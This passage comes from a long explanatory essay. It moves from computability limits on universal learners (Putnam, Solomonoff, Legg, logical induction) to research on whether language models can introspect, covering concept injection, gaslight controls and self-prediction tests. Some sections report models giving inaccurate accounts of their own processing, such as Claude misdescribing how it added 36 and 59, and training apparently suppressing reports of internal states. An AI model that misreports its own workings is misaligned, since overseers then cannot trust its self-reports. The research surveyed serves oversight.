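No learner can meet both demands. For example, under a rule that goes back to Laplace, if k of the first n bits were 1s, the probability that the next bit is 1 is (k + 1) / (n + 2). An opponent calculates this probability, then writes 0 as the next bit if it is above 0.5 and 1 otherwise.

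| Bits so far | Rule's probability of a 1 | Bit the opponent writes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 |

The result is the simple alternating sequence 10101…, but the rule never gives the correct bit a probability above 0.5. Its designer could add an exception that gives a probability of 0.9 to the pattern continuing if there are at least two bits and they have alternated so far. The opponent then writes 1001101010…, and the amended rule does no better than the original. Further exceptions don't help, because the opponent runs the new version. The sequence is always computable, since a program for it needs only the learner's code and an instruction to write the opposite of what the learner predicts.

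The opponent has to run the learner but doesn't have to understand it, so a neural network with billions of unreadable weights is as vulnerable as Laplace's rule, provided that it runs on a computer and always gives an answer. The network is still vulnerable if it keeps learning, because the opponent runs the learning too. Legg (2006) points out in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that random choices don't protect a learner either, because the opponent can estimate its probabilities by simulation and write the less likely bit.

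Putnam thought that scientists had a better method than Carnap's. They consider hypotheses in the order people propose them and use the first that fits all the data so far. This method will settle on any computable pattern that somebody eventually proposes. But no program can list all the computable patterns and nothing else, so the method needs a supply of hypotheses that no computer could provide. Sterkenburg objects that Carnap's approach would do equally well with the same supply. Both methods are easy to write down but leave out where the hypotheses come from.

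### A predictor that no computer can run

Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor in 1964 that does learn every computable sequence, and Leonid Levin later gave it a firm mathematical basis. Imagine feeding coin tosses into a general-purpose computer, which treats them as a program and prints bits. Let Q(x) be the probability that its output begins with the string x. The predictor's probability that x continues with a 1 is

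Q(x1) / Q(x)

where x1 is x with a 1 added at the end.

If a program of L bits prints the sequence, the coin tosses produce that program with probability 2^−L, so Q(x) never falls below 2^−L, however long x becomes. Whenever the predictor gives the actual next bit a probability of 0.5 or less, Q falls by at least half, so this can happen at most L times. For a sequence with a 100-bit program, the predictor makes at most 100 such mistakes, even if the sequence goes on forever.

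The definition takes one sentence, but no computer can evaluate it. Some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing another, and no general method can distinguish these from programs that are just slow. A computer can run more programs for longer to produce estimates of Q(x) that never fall and approach the true value. But no general method can determine how far the estimates still have to rise, so Putnam's opponent never gets a final probability to act on.

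A defender of Solomonoff could reply that a method of successive approximation is still a method. Among all predictors that a computer can approximate from below in this way, Q is the best in the sense that its total error exceeds any rival's by at most a fixed amount. Sterkenburg thinks this defence fails because a learner needs the ratio Q(x1) / Q(x), not Q itself. As the estimates of both numbers rise, their ratio can go up or down.

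He uses Putnam's argument to prove that no computer can approximate the ratio from below. Suppose one could. An opponent writes 0s until the estimated probability of another 0 passes 0.5. Since the estimate can only rise, the true probability must also be above 0.5, so the opponent writes a 1. The opponent then repeats the process. This produces a computable sequence on which the predictor goes wrong infinitely often, but Q goes wrong only finitely many times on any computable sequence.

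A computer can still produce estimates of the ratio that eventually settle on the right value, though nobody can tell when they have settled. But if such methods count as learners, Q is no longer the best of them, because each one fails to learn some sequence that another learns. Sterkenburg finds the same problem at every higher level of incomputability and concludes, with Putnam, that there is no universal learner. He objects to the claim that Q is the best possible learner, but Q still learns every computable sequence. People can read Q's definition and prove theorems about it, but they can't run it.

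### Powerful predictors must be long

Legg asked whether a predictor that can run on a computer could be both simple and powerful. He measured the complexity of a sequence by the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it, and measured the complexity of a predictor in the same way. He proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least about n.

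The proof uses Putnam's construction and measures complexity as program length in bits. The sequence that defeats a predictor can be generated by a program consisting of the predictor plus a short instruction to write the opposite of each prediction, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, the sequence that defeats it must have a complexity above n, so the predictor's own complexity can't be much below n.

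Legg's theorem links a system's power to the length of its program, and long programs are usually harder to read. It therefore seems to give stronger support than Reinhardt's theorem about knowing machines, which does not reduce what a machine can prove, for the idea that a system becomes less legible as it gains power.

A long learning rule can still be easy to read, even if it can't be fully checked. Legg describes a predictor that is barely longer than the minimum, and most of it is a single number, the count of programs of up to n bits that go on printing forever. The rest is a short procedure that runs all the programs of up to that length, waits until that many have printed enough, and copies one that matches the data. Anyone can follow this procedure, but no general method can check the number. If it is too high, the predictor waits forever, and if it is too low, the predictor may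 overlook a slow program.

A more serious weakness is that the theorem depends on sequences that nobody will ever meet. Legg proves that one short, fixed predictor learns every sequence generated by a program that, from some point on, prints the nth bit within 2^n steps. After seeing n bits, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts the next bit printed by the first program that matches the bits seen so far. The result would still hold with a far higher limit than 2^n, such as 2^(2^n). Only sequences that take even longer to compute require a long predictor, and Putnam's opponent can defeat the short one only with such a sequence.

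The short predictor is also too slow to use, since by the fiftieth bit it needs about 5 × 10^30 steps for a single prediction. Legg notes that his theorem also holds for measures of complexity that count both running time and length. A powerful predictor can therefore be short if it is slow enough. For sequences that could arise in practice, a short predictor may take far too long to run, but the theorem does not show that a predictor must be hard to read.

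Legg's other theorem is that in any given formal system, once n passes some limit, no one can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. Suppose a program searches through all proofs in a sound system until it finds a proof that some predictor does this, and then prints that predictor. The program only has to contain the system's rules and the number n, and even a million takes only 20 bits to write down. The program would then be a short description of the predictor it prints, but a predictor that powerful must have a complexity of about n. For large n this is a contradiction, so the proof does not exist. Legg estimates that for reasonable formal systems the limit is around 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text.

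Alexander's higher-ranked machines can certify lower ones, but an outsider can't get round Legg's limit in the same way, because it applies to anyone who uses the formal system. It also covers predictors written in clear code as much as scrambled ones. Legg concludes that beyond some point, developing very general predictors must become mainly experimental. Yet his limit also depends on the extremely slow sequences, since he proves that his short predictor learns all the faster ones.

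### A market for mathematical statements

Legg's short predictor has no special knowledge of itself. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at MIRI published a learner that does. They designed it to give probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Ordinary probability theory can't do this, because it requires certainty about every logical truth. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a perfectly consistent reasoner must already be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

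Each day, a slow theorem prover adds some theorems to a list, and the learner publishes a price for every statement. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents stands for a probability of 70 percent. Computer programs called traders buy and sell shares at these prices.

A trader *exploits* the learner if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. These are calculated by valuing its shares under every assignment of true and false that is logically compatible with the list so far. Suppose the learner always priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader that bought one share every day would risk only a limited sum before the theorem prover reached the statement, and would then gain 50 cents a day forever.

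A learner meets the *logical induction criterion* if no efficient trader exploits it. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to compute its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains why traders in this framework do not have to wait for a proof to be paid. If the market paid only for proved statements, its prices would reflect the chance that a statement is proved, not the chance that it is true. Under the actual rules, a trader can profit from statements that the theorem prover never settles. If the prover shows that at least one of two statements is true but never shows which, one share of each is worth at least $1 in total, so the learner can't keep selling the pair for 50 cents.

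Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the criterion. On day n, it does the following, leaving aside some details:

1. Take the first n traders from a list that includes every efficient trader.
2. Scale down each trader's orders so that it can't lose more than a set budget.
3. Add all the orders together, giving less weight to traders further down the list.
4. Search for prices at which this combined trader would gain at most 2^−n dollars, whichever statements turn out to be true.

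Suitable prices always exist because the rules require traders to change their orders gradually as prices change. If a trader buys a statement at a low price and sells it at a high one, there must be a price in between at which it does neither. The combined trader gains at most $1 in total (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …), so it can't exploit the learner. "Logical Induction" proves that if any efficient trader could exploit the learner, the combined trader could too, so no efficient trader can.

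Many good properties follow from this one criterion. If a quick program can generate a series of theorems with very long proofs, the learner's prices for them approach $1 long before the proofs arrive, because otherwise a trader could buy them cheaply and profit when the proofs came. If no efficient program can predict the late digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. In the long run, the learner also gives any string of observations at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff and Levin's predictor gives it.

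### What the learner believes about itself

The learner is a program, and arithmetic can describe programs, so the learner also sets prices for statements about its own prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these prices become accurate. For example, suppose a quick program can write down a series of statements, one for each day, and each day the learner prices the claim that its current price for that day's statement is between 60 and 70 cents. Over time, the price of the claim approaches $1 on days when the statement's price is clearly in that range, and zero on days when it is clearly outside it. The learner therefore has a description of itself, and what it reports about its current beliefs eventually becomes accurate.

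Gödel's diagonal construction seems to threaten this. For each day n, it gives a statement S that is true if and only if the price of S on day n is below 50 cents. If the price is 30 cents, S is true and traders should buy it. If the price is 60 cents, S is false and they should sell. As with Putnam's opponent, anyone who took a price below 50 cents as a prediction of "false", and any other price as a prediction of "true", would be wrong every day.

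The learner's price for S approaches 50 cents. If the threshold is 80 cents instead, the price approaches 80 cents. It ends up so close to the threshold that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on, and the traders have to treat S as 80 percent likely to be true. The learner never learns to predict these statements, but it doesn't become confidently wrong about them. Reinhardt's machine can't assign intermediate probabilities, because it either lists a sentence or doesn't.

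The learner also trusts its later beliefs. Löb's theorem prevents this kind of general self-trust in a reasoner that relies on proof, so Garrabrant and colleagues replace proof with high probability and aim for something like this:

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) is above p) is at least p

If the learner supposes that it will later be more than 95 percent sure of φ, it should already give φ at least 95 percent on that supposition. This exact condition fails for statements like S. If S is true only when its later price is below 50 cents, supposing that the later price is above 50 cents makes S certainly false. The theorem therefore lets the condition take effect gradually as the later price rises past p. The learner gives S almost no chance when it supposes that the later price will be exactly 50 cents, but about 50 percent when it supposes only that the price will be very close to 50 cents.

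This is much more self-trust than the proof-based agents had, but the learner still doesn't certify itself. It comes to expect that no proof up to a given length will derive a contradiction from its theory, even if that length grows extremely fast from day to day. But its probability that the theory has no contradictions at all never reaches 100 percent. The learner also doesn't choose actions, so it can't by itself determine which successor an agent should build.

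### What logical induction costs

The algorithm is far too slow to use because it searches for prices by trying possible sets one by one, while simulating more traders every day. Its guarantees cover only the long run. It would still meet the criterion if its prices for the first million days were random numbers.

No program can calculate in advance how long to wait, either. Such a program would give, for every theorem and every target below $1, a day after which the theorem's price stays above the target. We could then use it to decide whether any given statement is a theorem, which no program can do in general. We would search for a proof of the statement while using the calculated days to check its price against higher and higher targets. The search would find a proof if the statement is a theorem, and otherwise the price would eventually miss a target, because the price of a statement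 that isn't a theorem stays some distance below $1.

Self-knowledge is not the reason logical induction needs this computation. A version for a simpler language, in which the learner could not describe its own prices, would still have to simulate the traders and search for prices. Logical induction is therefore a counterexample to the idea that a learner must give up power to have accurate beliefs about itself, though it is not a practical learner.

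A logical inductor has a short definition, but a person can understand all of it and still not understand what the inductor has learned. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the work, that the way the learner updates its beliefs is "not very transparent". A complete explanation of why it prices a conjecture at 80 cents would list the orders placed by an enormous number of programs, most of which nobody designed for the purpose. Similarly, people can read AlphaGo Zero's training method but not the judgements that result from it.

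### Agents that include themselves in the world

Standard theories of learning agents separate the agent from its environment. The agent predicts what it will observe after each possible action, but it treats the action as a free choice and doesn't try to predict it. This becomes awkward when the environment contains other agents trying to predict the first one.

Meulemans and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, give the agent beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent. It starts with a probability for every universe in some list and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it acts and observes. Averaging over the universes gives two kinds of prediction:

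- the self-model, ρ(next action, given the history so far)
- the environment model, ρ(next observation, given the history and that action)

Since each universe contains everyone, the agent can also take into account that others are forming beliefs about it.

A mixture of this kind learns reliably when the true universe is on the list, but Putnam's argument implies that this is hard to arrange. If the list contains every computable universe, no computer can calculate the average over it, and a universe containing an agent that acts on that average will generally not be on the agent's list. A shorter list makes the average computable but may leave out the agent's actual behaviour.

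A logical inductor can refer to its own code, whereas this agent learns its self-model from a record of its actions and observations. Another observer with the same record and starting beliefs would predict the agent's next action equally well, so the self-model gives the agent no privileged access to its own workings.

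## What language models can report about their own processing

A language model might know itself better than an agent that learns about itself only from its own record, because the model could have privileged access to its activations. Researchers can also partly read those activations, so they can check a model's descriptions of itself. In one such check, a model wrongly described how it had solved a simple arithmetic problem.

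### Adding 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59. They used a separately trained approximation of the network, made of *features*, which are patterns of activity that each respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. Two chains of features ran side by side:

- One chain estimated the size of the sum. Features for "about 36" and "about 60" led to a feature for "the sum is near 92".
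- The other chain found the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated something like a line from a memorised addition table, which led to "the sum ends in 5".

Claude answered 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Claude said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens.

Schools teach addition this way, but the traced circuit worked differently. The researchers confirmed that the addition-table feature affects what Claude writes. It was also active when Claude completed a citation to volume 36 of a journal, where adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

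Claude learned to add through training that favored whatever method predicted the right digits. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written. Nothing in this training forces Claude's explanation to match the method it uses, so the explanation is closer to the message on the thermostat's display than to MYCIN's answers.

This example shows that a model can get an answer right and still be wrong about how it got there. It covers only one sum, traced through an approximation of the model, so it doesn't show how often models misdescribe themselves. Claude's explanation describes a valid way to add, but someone who used it to predict Claude's mistakes would look for slips in carrying, a step that the researchers did not find in the circuit.

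### Injecting a concept

If Claude had used the schoolbook method, its explanation would have been true, but perhaps only by luck. To find out whether a report depends on an internal state, researchers have to change the state without changing the text.

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this by concept injection. To get a vector for a word such as "bread", he recorded a model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then added this vector, v, to the activations h at one layer:

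h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the injection. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The wording was the same whether or not Lindsey had injected anything, so the model couldn't find the answer in the text.

When a researcher injected a vector for text in capital letters into Claude Opus 4.1, the model reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept. At the best layer for injection, about two-thirds of the way through the network, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20 percent of trials. Anthropic's released models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection.

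Lindsey checked whether the vectors simply made the model more likely to answer yes, and found that they did not do so on unrelated questions where the right answer was no. Random vectors worked much less well, succeeding in only 9 of 100 trials even at four times the usual strength. The model also relied heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked the model only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, an injection raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 percent, but just 2 of the 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the concept as an internal state.

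Another experiment tested whether models use their earlier activations without being asked to introspect. Lindsey forced Opus 4.1 to give an out-of-place answer, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to write that. Normally it called the word an accident. If he added the vector for "bread" to the activations from before the answer, the model more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes explained why bread had come to mind. Adding the vector after the answer had no similar effect. The model's judgement about its intention therefore depended on its earlier activations, although the explanations it gave were made up.

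Lindsey sets four requirements for introspective awareness. A report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and that dependence must not come from the model reading text it has already written. The model must also represent the fact that it is in the state, and not merely put the state into words. A model that says "bread" because of an injection would fail this requirement. Lindsey says his experiments give only indirect evidence on it, and much of the later dispute is about whether models meet it.

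### What an outsider could work out

Siyuan Song and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter definition that requires privileged access, and Lindsey finds it more compelling than the earlier ones. Under this definition, a process counts as introspection only if it gives information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation.

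Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its words. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), when models were asked to report their own temperature, their answers followed the style of the text they had just written, whatever the actual setting. A different model could estimate the temperature just as well from the same prompt and text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result from Song and colleagues. A model's stated judgement of whether a sentence was grammatical matched its own probabilities for the sentence no more closely than it matched other models' probabilities.

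*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) applied this test to two published experiments where models seemed to read their own activations. In one, Ji-An and colleagues measured a model's activations for a set of sentences and used the measurements to sort the sentences into two groups. They showed the model examples with their group labels and asked it to label new sentences. It did better than chance, which seemed to require access to the activations.

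Singh and colleagues found two ways a language model could predict labels based on its own activations without introspection. Some of the labels matched whether a sentence described something unethical, such as telling a crying baby that one hates her, which anyone can tell from the sentence. When the researchers based the labels on an arbitrary pattern in the activations that was unrelated to the meaning, accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label. For another set of labels, a simple classifier that saw only the network's input, before any layer had processed it, did as well as the model or better.

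The other experiment, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, gave models false evidence, for example that the capital of France is Rome. The models had to report how strongly their activations favoured the true or the false answer. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier that saw only the input numbers for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", with nothing to indicate a conflict. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the classifier was right about the true answer's strength 57 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the model itself.

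These controls remove the reason for thinking the models used their activations, though they don't prove that the models ignored them. Evidence from concept injection is harder to dismiss, because the text contains no clue to the injected concept. Singh and colleagues accept that it meets the requirement of privileged access, but object that it does not establish *second-order computation*, in which a system represents something about its own states.

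Self-report in language models has been compared with reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, but a "reflective" program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a model's activations exceeded a certain size could detect many injections into those activations without describing anything, so high accuracy alone doesn't show that a model is monitoring itself.

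### Mistaking a prompt for an injection

An injection makes a model's state unusual, so if every unusual trial in an experiment is an injection, the model can succeed just by detecting that something is odd. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which they left the activations alone and changed only the prompt. This "gaslight" prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

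Outsiders have no access to Claude's activations, so the replication used two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B. Both reproduced Lindsey's basic result, with a fair number of detections and few false alarms. But both also labelled many of the gaslight trials as injections. This may be partly because they could report only an injection or nothing unusual, and neither option accurately describes an odd prompt.

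Singh and colleagues then added the missing option. Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed this version, though it had largely succeeded at the simpler one. The three models could sometimes detect something unusual, but not whether it came from the text or from inside the network.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reply in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* that detecting anomalies can itself be introspection. They count a report as introspective access if a change inside the network causes it and it does more than put that change directly into words. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "introspection" means. On either view, the reports in these experiments can be accurate and useful, and can depend on the network's actual state, without describing how the network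 works.

### Why models guess "apple"

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 percent of coherent answers and Llama in 31.7 percent, with no false alarms in 80 control trials. Neither model named the right concept more than 14 percent of the time.

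Qwen's and Llama's wrong guesses had little to do with the concepts the researchers had injected. "Apple" made up 74.8 percent of Qwen's wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common one. Qwen's other wrong guesses tended to be concrete and pleasant things. If the models had partial information about the injected concept, one would expect near misses, such as "cake" for "bread".

Three further experiments separate detecting an injection from naming it:

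- When the researchers placed the concept word earlier in the conversation, correct naming improved more than detection did.
- When they stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer, it detected injections about as often but, for injections in later layers, mentioned the concept much less.
- Qwen's wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into an answer. Correct ones took longer, about 43 words on average for injections at one of the layers tested.

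Lederman and Mahowald infer that the models first detect a disturbance and identify its content only later, when the continuing injection pushes their text towards the right word. The models would then not be finding the correct name through self-examination. Lederman and Mahowald compare this with an influential 1977 account by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people make up plausible explanations of their own mental processes.

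*Latent Introspection* (2026) gives some evidence that models retain more of the content. The researchers injected a concept into Qwen 32B only during the first turn of a conversation, then asked about it afterwards. The model's probabilities for nine possible concepts carried up to 1.66 bits of information about which one had been injected, compared with about 3.17 bits for perfect identification. Lederman and Mahowald object that the injection may simply have made the word for the injected concept more likely, which would not require the model to recognise anything about its state.

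Even the evidence that models detect injections is weaker than the absence of false alarms suggests. Injections in some layers made Qwen about as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. At one setting where it did distinguish the two, it still claimed 29 percent of the time to feel as though it had hands, and it answered yes 16.3 percent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it gave either of these answers, so a bias towards yes explains only part of the result.

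The models also sometimes failed to report an injection that their middle layers had registered. When they answered that they detected nothing, those layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times as strongly as in trials without an injection, but later layers suppressed this signal. *Latent Introspection* also found that the signal weakened in the final layers.

### The circuit behind a report

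In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, looked for the circuit that determines whether the model answers yes or no. In Gemma 3 27B, they found "gate" features that promote the answer "no" by default. Other features, in the layers soon after the injection, respond to disturbances in many directions and suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer yes. Naming the concept relies on largely separate parts of later layers, as Lederman and Mahowald's results would suggest.

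Anthropic's researchers had found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku for questions about people. Features for "can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. This circuit is separate from the ones that retrieve facts, so it can misfire. When the researchers asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper he did not write, apparently because his name was familiar enough to suppress the default. A model's reports that it knows something or detects something can thus both come from small dedicated circuits that respond to rough cues.

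Macar and colleagues also tested whether the injected vectors work only by pushing the model towards "yes". For pairs of easily detected concepts A and B, they injected the difference A − B and then its opposite, B − A. In 23.3 percent of pairs, the model detected both injections. A single direction that promoted "yes" couldn't explain this, because one of the two injections would push the model away from "yes".

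Nobody had trained the models for this task. Before the training that turns it into an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 42 percent of the time, whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues compared successive versions of OLMo, an open model whose developers publish its training stages, and traced the ability to tell these cases apart to preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Training on good answers alone did not produce this ability, and the subject matter of the pairs made little difference.

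Other parts of a model's training seem to hide what it can detect. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. They suspect that models learn to deny having thoughts or internal states, which would lower detection in these tests. Lindsey's figure of 20 percent may therefore partly reflect what Claude has learned to say about itself.

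Zou and colleagues asked models to locate an injection instead of asking whether there was one. They changed the activations at one of ten words, or at none, and the model had to give the word's label immediately. Three smaller open models found the right word in 44 to 66 percent of injected trials, compared with 10 percent for guessing among the ten. The researchers used only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, so these figures are probably higher than they would be for typical concepts. On trials without an injection, the Llama model correctly answered "none" only 63 percent of the time.

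The researchers then identified which attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention mechanism, produce these answers. A group of 32 heads influences whether the model reports a position. One or two heads in a later layer help select which position it reports. When the researchers made these later heads attend to a different word, that word became the most common answer. This shows in some detail how a change inside the network becomes a report about that change.

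### Information that never reaches the answer

A model may contain accurate information about itself and still not report it. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (August 2026), Ferrara altered the computation of eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion weights and asked them whether anything had changed. He measured the probability that a model would rate "something changed" higher for an altered run than for an unaltered one. Guessing scores 0.5, and the models scored 0.5007.

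A simple classifier using the same activations identified altered runs with 75 percent accuracy in one model and 95.8 percent in another. A third model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but it stated lower confidence when Ferrara had altered something. The networks therefore held the information but, in Ferrara's view, lacked a path from it to the answer. Training could create one, since a model he fine-tuned for this task made almost no mistakes.

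*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found the same gap with a state that represents pain. Injecting it changed a model's behaviour, and the state remained readable where the answer forms. But the model reported it no more often than in matched control runs, except in one case, where the excess was 2.2 percentage points.

Results like these depend heavily on how the test is set up. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) asked the 32-billion-weight version of OLMo 3 which of nine sentences they had altered internally. It was right 89.6 percent of the time when they altered the first layer, but only 37.7 percent when they altered a layer slightly further in. So a failure in one layer is weak evidence that a model can't report such changes at all.

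Rubin and colleagues also give a reason to interpret the successes cautiously. Early in OLMo's training, a simple classifier could already find the altered sentence with 98.3 percent accuracy, while the model's own answers were no better than chance. With strong injections, a classifier beat chance even on untrained networks with random weights. An injection leaves a trace that is easy to find, unlike the two chains of features that add 36 and 59, so a model could report an injection without a general ability to examine its own computation.

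Injections are also artificial and never occur in ordinary use. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) links them to more natural cases. In a model trained to report signals that arise in its normal processing, the components that detect anomalies also contributed to those reports. The paper takes no position on whether models have privileged access without such training. In a November 2026 review of the evidence, Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

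### Predicting one's own answers

Models can also show self-knowledge by predicting what they will do. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, built a test called Introspect-Bench with four tasks, in which models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first:

- predict a particular word, such as the fifth, of the answer it would give to a prompt
- predict which side it would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it
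- identify which of five similar questions had led to one of its answers
- write clues to a secret word that a fresh copy of itself could guess

In Introspect-Bench, models on average predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it. Naphade and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. But Song and colleagues had already objected to a similar argument, which Binder and colleagues made about models trained to predict themselves. According to Lindsey, Song and colleagues found that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones. Every model is most similar to itself, and they found no advantage in self-prediction beyond what this similarity would produce. Introspect-Bench compares models from different companies, so its results can't rule out the same explanation.

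On ethical dilemmas, GPT-5.2's predictions of what it would choose after reasoning matched its eventual choices more closely than its immediate answers did. Naphade and colleagues examined Qwen3 32B to see how this might work. The model spread its attention more widely over the text when asked to predict its choice than when asked to choose directly. Copying the wider attention pattern into a direct answer reproduced 23.9 percent of the difference between the two responses. This suggests that asking for a prediction works partly by making the model attend to more of the dilemma, which would not require it to inspect its own processing.

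Predicting an answer is also different from knowing how one reaches it. Claude 3.5 Haiku could presumably have predicted that it would answer 95.

### Do stronger models know themselves better?

If reasoning power and self-knowledge necessarily competed, stronger models should give worse reports about themselves. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested six small Llama and Gemma models before any special training. Among the Gemma models, accuracy at comparing the strengths of injections rose from about 85 percent in the smallest to 95 percent in the largest.

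In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained models to choose products for invented characters, such as a washing machine for Gregor Samsa. Each character had weights for five attributes, such as noise and price, that the training never stated. The researchers then asked the models to state those weights. A correct answer would describe the rule behind the choices, which is much closer to a belief-forming procedure than an injected word is.

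| Research | Models compared | Do stronger models report better? |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Nine Claude models | The two strongest did best, with no clear order among the rest |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B | The larger model coped better with one change to the prompt |
| *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* | Six models, 1 to 26 billion weights | Generally yes, with exceptions |
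| Naphade and colleagues | Ten models from several companies | No clear order |
| Atkinson and colleagues | Qwen3 models, 0.6 to 32 billion weights | Only the largest began to report its learned preferences accurately |

None of these comparisons shows the decline in self-reporting we would expect if there were a necessary trade-off between it and reasoning power. But they are weak evidence against such a trade-off, because the models differ in training as well as strength, and stronger models may just be better at following unusual instructions. The tests also keep the reporting task the same, while a stronger model has more processing to describe. A model could get better at noticing injected words and still be able to describe a shrinking share of what it does.

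Atkinson and colleagues avoid the first problem by following one 32-billion-weight model through its training. After 1,000 steps, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden preferences, but its stated preferences had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. The model became slightly better at choosing and much better at describing how it chose, although no one had trained it on descriptions.

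The researchers think the difference lies in where the network stores the preferences. In models that described themselves badly, the layers that mattered most for choosing came later than those that mattered most for describing, whereas the two coincided in models that described themselves well. The researchers tested this on a 14-billion-weight model that had learned to choose well but could not describe its preferences accurately. When they allowed training to change only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, its descriptions became much more accurate. Its choices still matched the hidden preferences with a correlation of at least 0.75, compared with about 0.9 for models trained without the restriction, so the restriction may have made its choices somewhat less accurate.

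## Language models trained to describe themselves

Atkinson and colleagues improved a model's self-descriptions by restricting which layers could learn its preferences. A more direct method is to train a model on correct descriptions of itself. Ordinary training does little to encourage such descriptions, as Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 showed. Researchers who want a capable model to describe itself accurately therefore need a source of true answers. They also need to test the model's other abilities before and after the training to see whether it weakens them, and most have not done so.

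### Predicting a short answer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) recorded a model's responses to prompts, then trained the same model to predict some property of each response, such as its second letter, without writing the response first. GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of prompts rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent after training on 30,000 examples.

They also trained GPT-4o on records of Llama 3.1 70B's behaviour. GPT-4o then predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8 percent of the time, while Llama, trained on the same records, predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 percent of the time. Although GPT-4o is the more capable model, its accuracy levelled off at about 35 percent when it was trained on more records.

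Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, with some layers working out the response and later ones picking out its second letter. This would explain why the method worked only on simple tasks. When predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, models did no better than guessing the most common answer, and one forward pass can't produce a whole review. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would sway Llama's answer. Llama was right 74.5 percent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 percent. Training did not consistently improve performance on most other tests of self-knowledge, and the main experiments did not measure changes in general ability.

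### Reporting decision weights

A model that simulates its answer still can't say what the answer depended on. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested this with invented shoppers and hidden weights, as Atkinson and colleagues later did. There were 100 shoppers, including a Macbeth who chooses between flats. Each shopper had five random weights between −100 and 100, and preferred the option with the higher total

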